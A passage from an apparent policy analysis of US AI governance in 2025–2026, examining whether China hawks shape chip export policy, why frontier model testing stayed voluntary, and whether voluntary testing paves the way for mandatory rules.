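| Foundation for American Innovation | Against: joint letter on the 2027 defence bill, 2026 | Unclear: warned about untested agents, 2 November 2026 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Against: backed the three chip bills, July 2026 | For: letter to the Senate, 16 September 2026 |

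Nobody in the table has a record that clearly fits the simple account, in which hawks support chip controls and oppose binding tests. Ernst and Scott sound like that kind of hawk, but a senator's remark about competing with China doesn't show how they would vote on a testing bill or a chip sale.

Most senators have not had a separate vote on chips. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers first, as part of a defence bill. The bill passed 77 to 20, with the chip measure in a package of "noncontroversial amendments", according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). A senator could therefore have voted yes because of other parts of the bill, such as ships and soldiers' pay.

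Export controls and AI testing also tend to fall to different committees. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which Mast chairs, handles export controls. In the Senate, a bill on AI testing is more likely to go through the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. Mast or Banks can therefore be among the leading China hawks in Congress without having to decide whether Anthropic should submit a model to the government.

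Hawley is the clearest example of a China hawk who wants compulsory tests. Roll Call described his position as at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House. An earlier Republican bill, Senator Mitt Romney's Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of December 2024, would also have made review compulsory.

The people who oppose rules are a mixed group too. Trump has resisted regulation and allowed chip sales, so he is hardly a hawk on the issue hawks care about most. *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026), a piece on a conservative site that took Paul's side, reports that Paul blocked the bill because of its risks and the need to understand AI regulation better. Neither reason depends on China. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill* (2026) reports that Kennedy had asked the Senate to advance the bill for safety reasons,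 so concern about safety doesn't always lead a senator to propose testing either.

Cruz cites the race with China among other arguments. He said Warner's bill gave the new board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wants federal standards to deal with the differences among state laws. His objection on 29 September shows only that he opposed Warner's bill. He may accept some binding rules, since he is working on a bill about catastrophic risks with the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

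### Do hawks set the policy?

The administration that chose voluntary testing also loosened limits on chip sales. Its decisions went back and forth, but since July 2025 it has generally moved towards allowing more sales.

| Date | Decision or event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The administration bans sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall just below the existing limits |
| July 2025 | It reverses the ban |
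| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of two much stronger chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department replaces a presumption of denial for these chips with case-by-case review |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | The department approves exports of 879,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping the chips it has licences for |

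The January rule limits total shipments of each chip to 50% of its American sales. Exporters must certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers run checks to keep the chips away from the military. The Treasury also collects a 25% tariff on covered chips bound for China, though this may be illegal. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a statute bars the export bureau from charging for licences.

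Lutnick told Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" the conditions. Hawks doubt that anyone can enforce them, since a buyer can move chips elsewhere once they are in China. In January, a witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish think tank, warned Mast's committee that myths about AI were leading policymakers toward "a losing path" (FDD, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, 2026).

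The licensing figures are the strongest evidence against the idea that hawks lead. Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips in six months, and the department approved about a quarter of them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report based on the committee's documents. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both are on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged links to the Chinese military, as are two smaller buyers, Baidu and BYD. The four account for nearly a third of the approved chips.

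Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, also pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were approved. Kessler told Mast's committee on 14 July that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion worth in a single quarter, then stopped shipping and left China out of its forecast for data-centre sales (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). US licence terms had delayed some deliveries, and Beijing had also told Chinese technology companies to pause their orders. The approvals are therefore a better guide than the deliveries to what the administration wanted.

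Sacks, who was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave the reasoning behind the sales. He argued that the United States keeps some leverage if Chinese AI runs on American chips, whereas a ban gives Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei a protected market. Someone worried about Chinese power could accept this argument, but it supports selling the chips, which hawks oppose.

The AI Action Plan, which ordered the testing, also changed the approach to exports. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary from the think tank CNAS, Janet Egan observed that the plan made spreading American technology abroad a cornerstone of AI leadership, whereas Biden had relied mainly on restriction. An administration that wants American companies to sell as much as possible also has an obvious reason to keep testing voluntary.

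Hawks have had some influence. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) points out that the January rule took up the core principles of his GAIN AI Act. It also presents the AI OVERWATCH Act as writing the administration's own controls into law, but the version the House committee passed would go further and cancel every existing licence for the chips it covers. The administration still restricts the most advanced chips.

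Hawks also win committee votes easily. Mast's committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2 in January, although Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) noted that the bill had "a prominent opponent in the Trump White House". The committee passed the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March and the MATCH Act 36 to 8 in April.

China hawks did worse in 2025. A House proposal by the Republican John Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi never reached a floor vote, lawyers writing on Mondaq reported. The GAIN AI Act, a chip measure, got further, but Congress dropped it from the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. Hawks have large majorities on the committee that handles exports, but the president's advisers have had more say over what happens.

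By the end of May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese companies. But two weeks later it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest model.

### Why is testing voluntary?

If hawks didn't choose to make testing voluntary, there are three other likely explanations: industry influence, the president's wish to avoid regulation, and the lack of any statute that would let him compel a test. Each implies something different about the signing that the White House cancelled in May 2026 and the bills that senators blocked in September.

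| Explanation | What it predicts for the May signing | What it predicts for the September bills |
|---|---|---|
| Industry influence | Companies complain and the White House softens the order | Bills fail if industry opposes them but advance if it asks for rules |
| The president's wish to avoid regulation | Trump drops or weakens anything that resembles a rule | Bills fail even if industry asks for rules |
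| No statute | Lawyers take out whatever the president has no power to order | The White House asks Congress for the missing power |

Industry influence best explains what happened to the draft order in May. CPO Magazine reports that technology leaders, whom it doesn't name, made last-minute calls opposing it. The draft had more compulsory elements and a longer review period than the order Trump signed in June. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the June order "got the balance right".

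The lack of a statute probably had some effect too, since officials were discussing legal authority in a draft dated three days after the cancelled signing. But lawyers would normally raise that problem before the executives arrived for the ceremony. The lack of a statute also wouldn't explain the shorter review, because a president can invite companies to volunteer for 90 days as easily as for 30.

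The industry explanation is much harder to square with September, because if Washington simply did what AI executives wanted, some kind of bill should have moved that month. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the industry's increasingly urgent warnings "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". On 13 September House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation". The next day Trump asked on social media when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX".

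The industry is divided because chipmakers profit from sales to China, while AI developers have to compete with the Chinese companies that buy the chips. An executive can also ask for regulation in public and have lobbyists oppose every actual bill. The technology industry strongly opposed the three chip bills, but the House committee passed all of them, so industry opposition is not enough to stop a bill at that stage.

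The lack of a statute can't explain why Trump signed the Accord in September, which leaves legislation for later. If he had wanted to compel tests but lacked the power, he could have endorsed Hawley's bill or Warner's, either of which would have supplied the statute. He answered "Because they're outstanding people" when asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves.

The president's wish to avoid regulation therefore fits both episodes better than the other explanations do. Industry lobbying probably explains why the White House changed its mind on the day of the signing, and the lack of a statute explains why the June order could not go much further. Neither explains why the administration kept resisting rules after AI companies began asking for them and senators offered to write them.

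This explanation also has weaknesses. Trump nearly signed the stricter order in May, so his alarm about Mythos temporarily outweighed his dislike of regulation. He doesn't seem to mind using government power over AI companies, as the export controls on Anthropic showed, but he resists a standing rule that would bind the companies and limit his own discretion. The blocked bills are limited evidence, since a single senator stopped each of them and Paul's stated reasons had nothing to do with the president's wishes.

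### A foundation or a substitute?

Safety advocates disagree about whether voluntary testing brings compulsory testing closer. In 2025 many treated it as a foundation for compulsory testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed CAISI's survival that June, and a month later Nonnecke compared the Action Plan's evaluation system to Food and Drug Administration approval. She was describing what she hoped testing would become, since the plan gives nobody the power to block a release.

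The reporting of software flaws offers a precedent for such hopes. Diana Kelley of Noma Security told CPO Magazine that it began largely as voluntary cooperation between researchers and vendors, and became more effective once organisations added response deadlines and public accountability. She said voluntary frameworks also gain force when buyers, auditors, insurers and regulators start to expect them.

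Model testing has few of these supports so far. The White House has kept its testing framework secret, which rules out most public accountability, and the June order doesn't tie federal contracts to taking part in testing. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software company Black Duck said the order "expands the national-security audience, not the legal authority". He considers it unclear whether Congress will link testing to federal purchasing or export approvals.

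By September 2026 more advocates were worried that voluntary measures would replace rules. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups called companies' recent commitments "a step forward" but said they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The groups asked for government-set standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. The signatories ranged from Common Cause and Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

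The lobby group had already asked lawmakers in 2025 to give CAISI more authority, so its position had not really changed. In the letter, it cites new evidence from the summer's incidents with AI agents and several whistleblowers' accounts. It also warns Congress not to give up strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards, because that would replace binding rules with a voluntary federal scheme.

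Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves when they could maximise their value instead. At the hearing on 30 September, Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the safety organisation Apollo Research, recommended requiring evaluations as part of a company's development and internal use of AI, which goes well beyond CAISI's voluntary agreements.

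Johnson's remarks outside the White House on 29 September give the critics some support. He praised the companies' statement of principles and did not commit to any legislation. He had opposed burdensome rules before the Accord existed, so the pledge may not have changed his mind, but it gave him something to cite instead of a bill.

The other side can point to Democrats who want to build on federal testing. On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework for AI legislation that includes a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Such a law would be easier to carry out because CAISI already has scientists, methods and working relationships with the companies. Voluntary testing may well prepare the government to run compulsory tests while also making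 it easier for politicians to put them off.

Hawley's position is better for safety advocates than the administration's because he bases his case on national security but wants the tests to be mandatory and broad. However, they would need many more Republicans to agree with him. When Roll Call reported on his opinion piece, it could say only that "at least one Republican" supported mandatory testing of frontier models.
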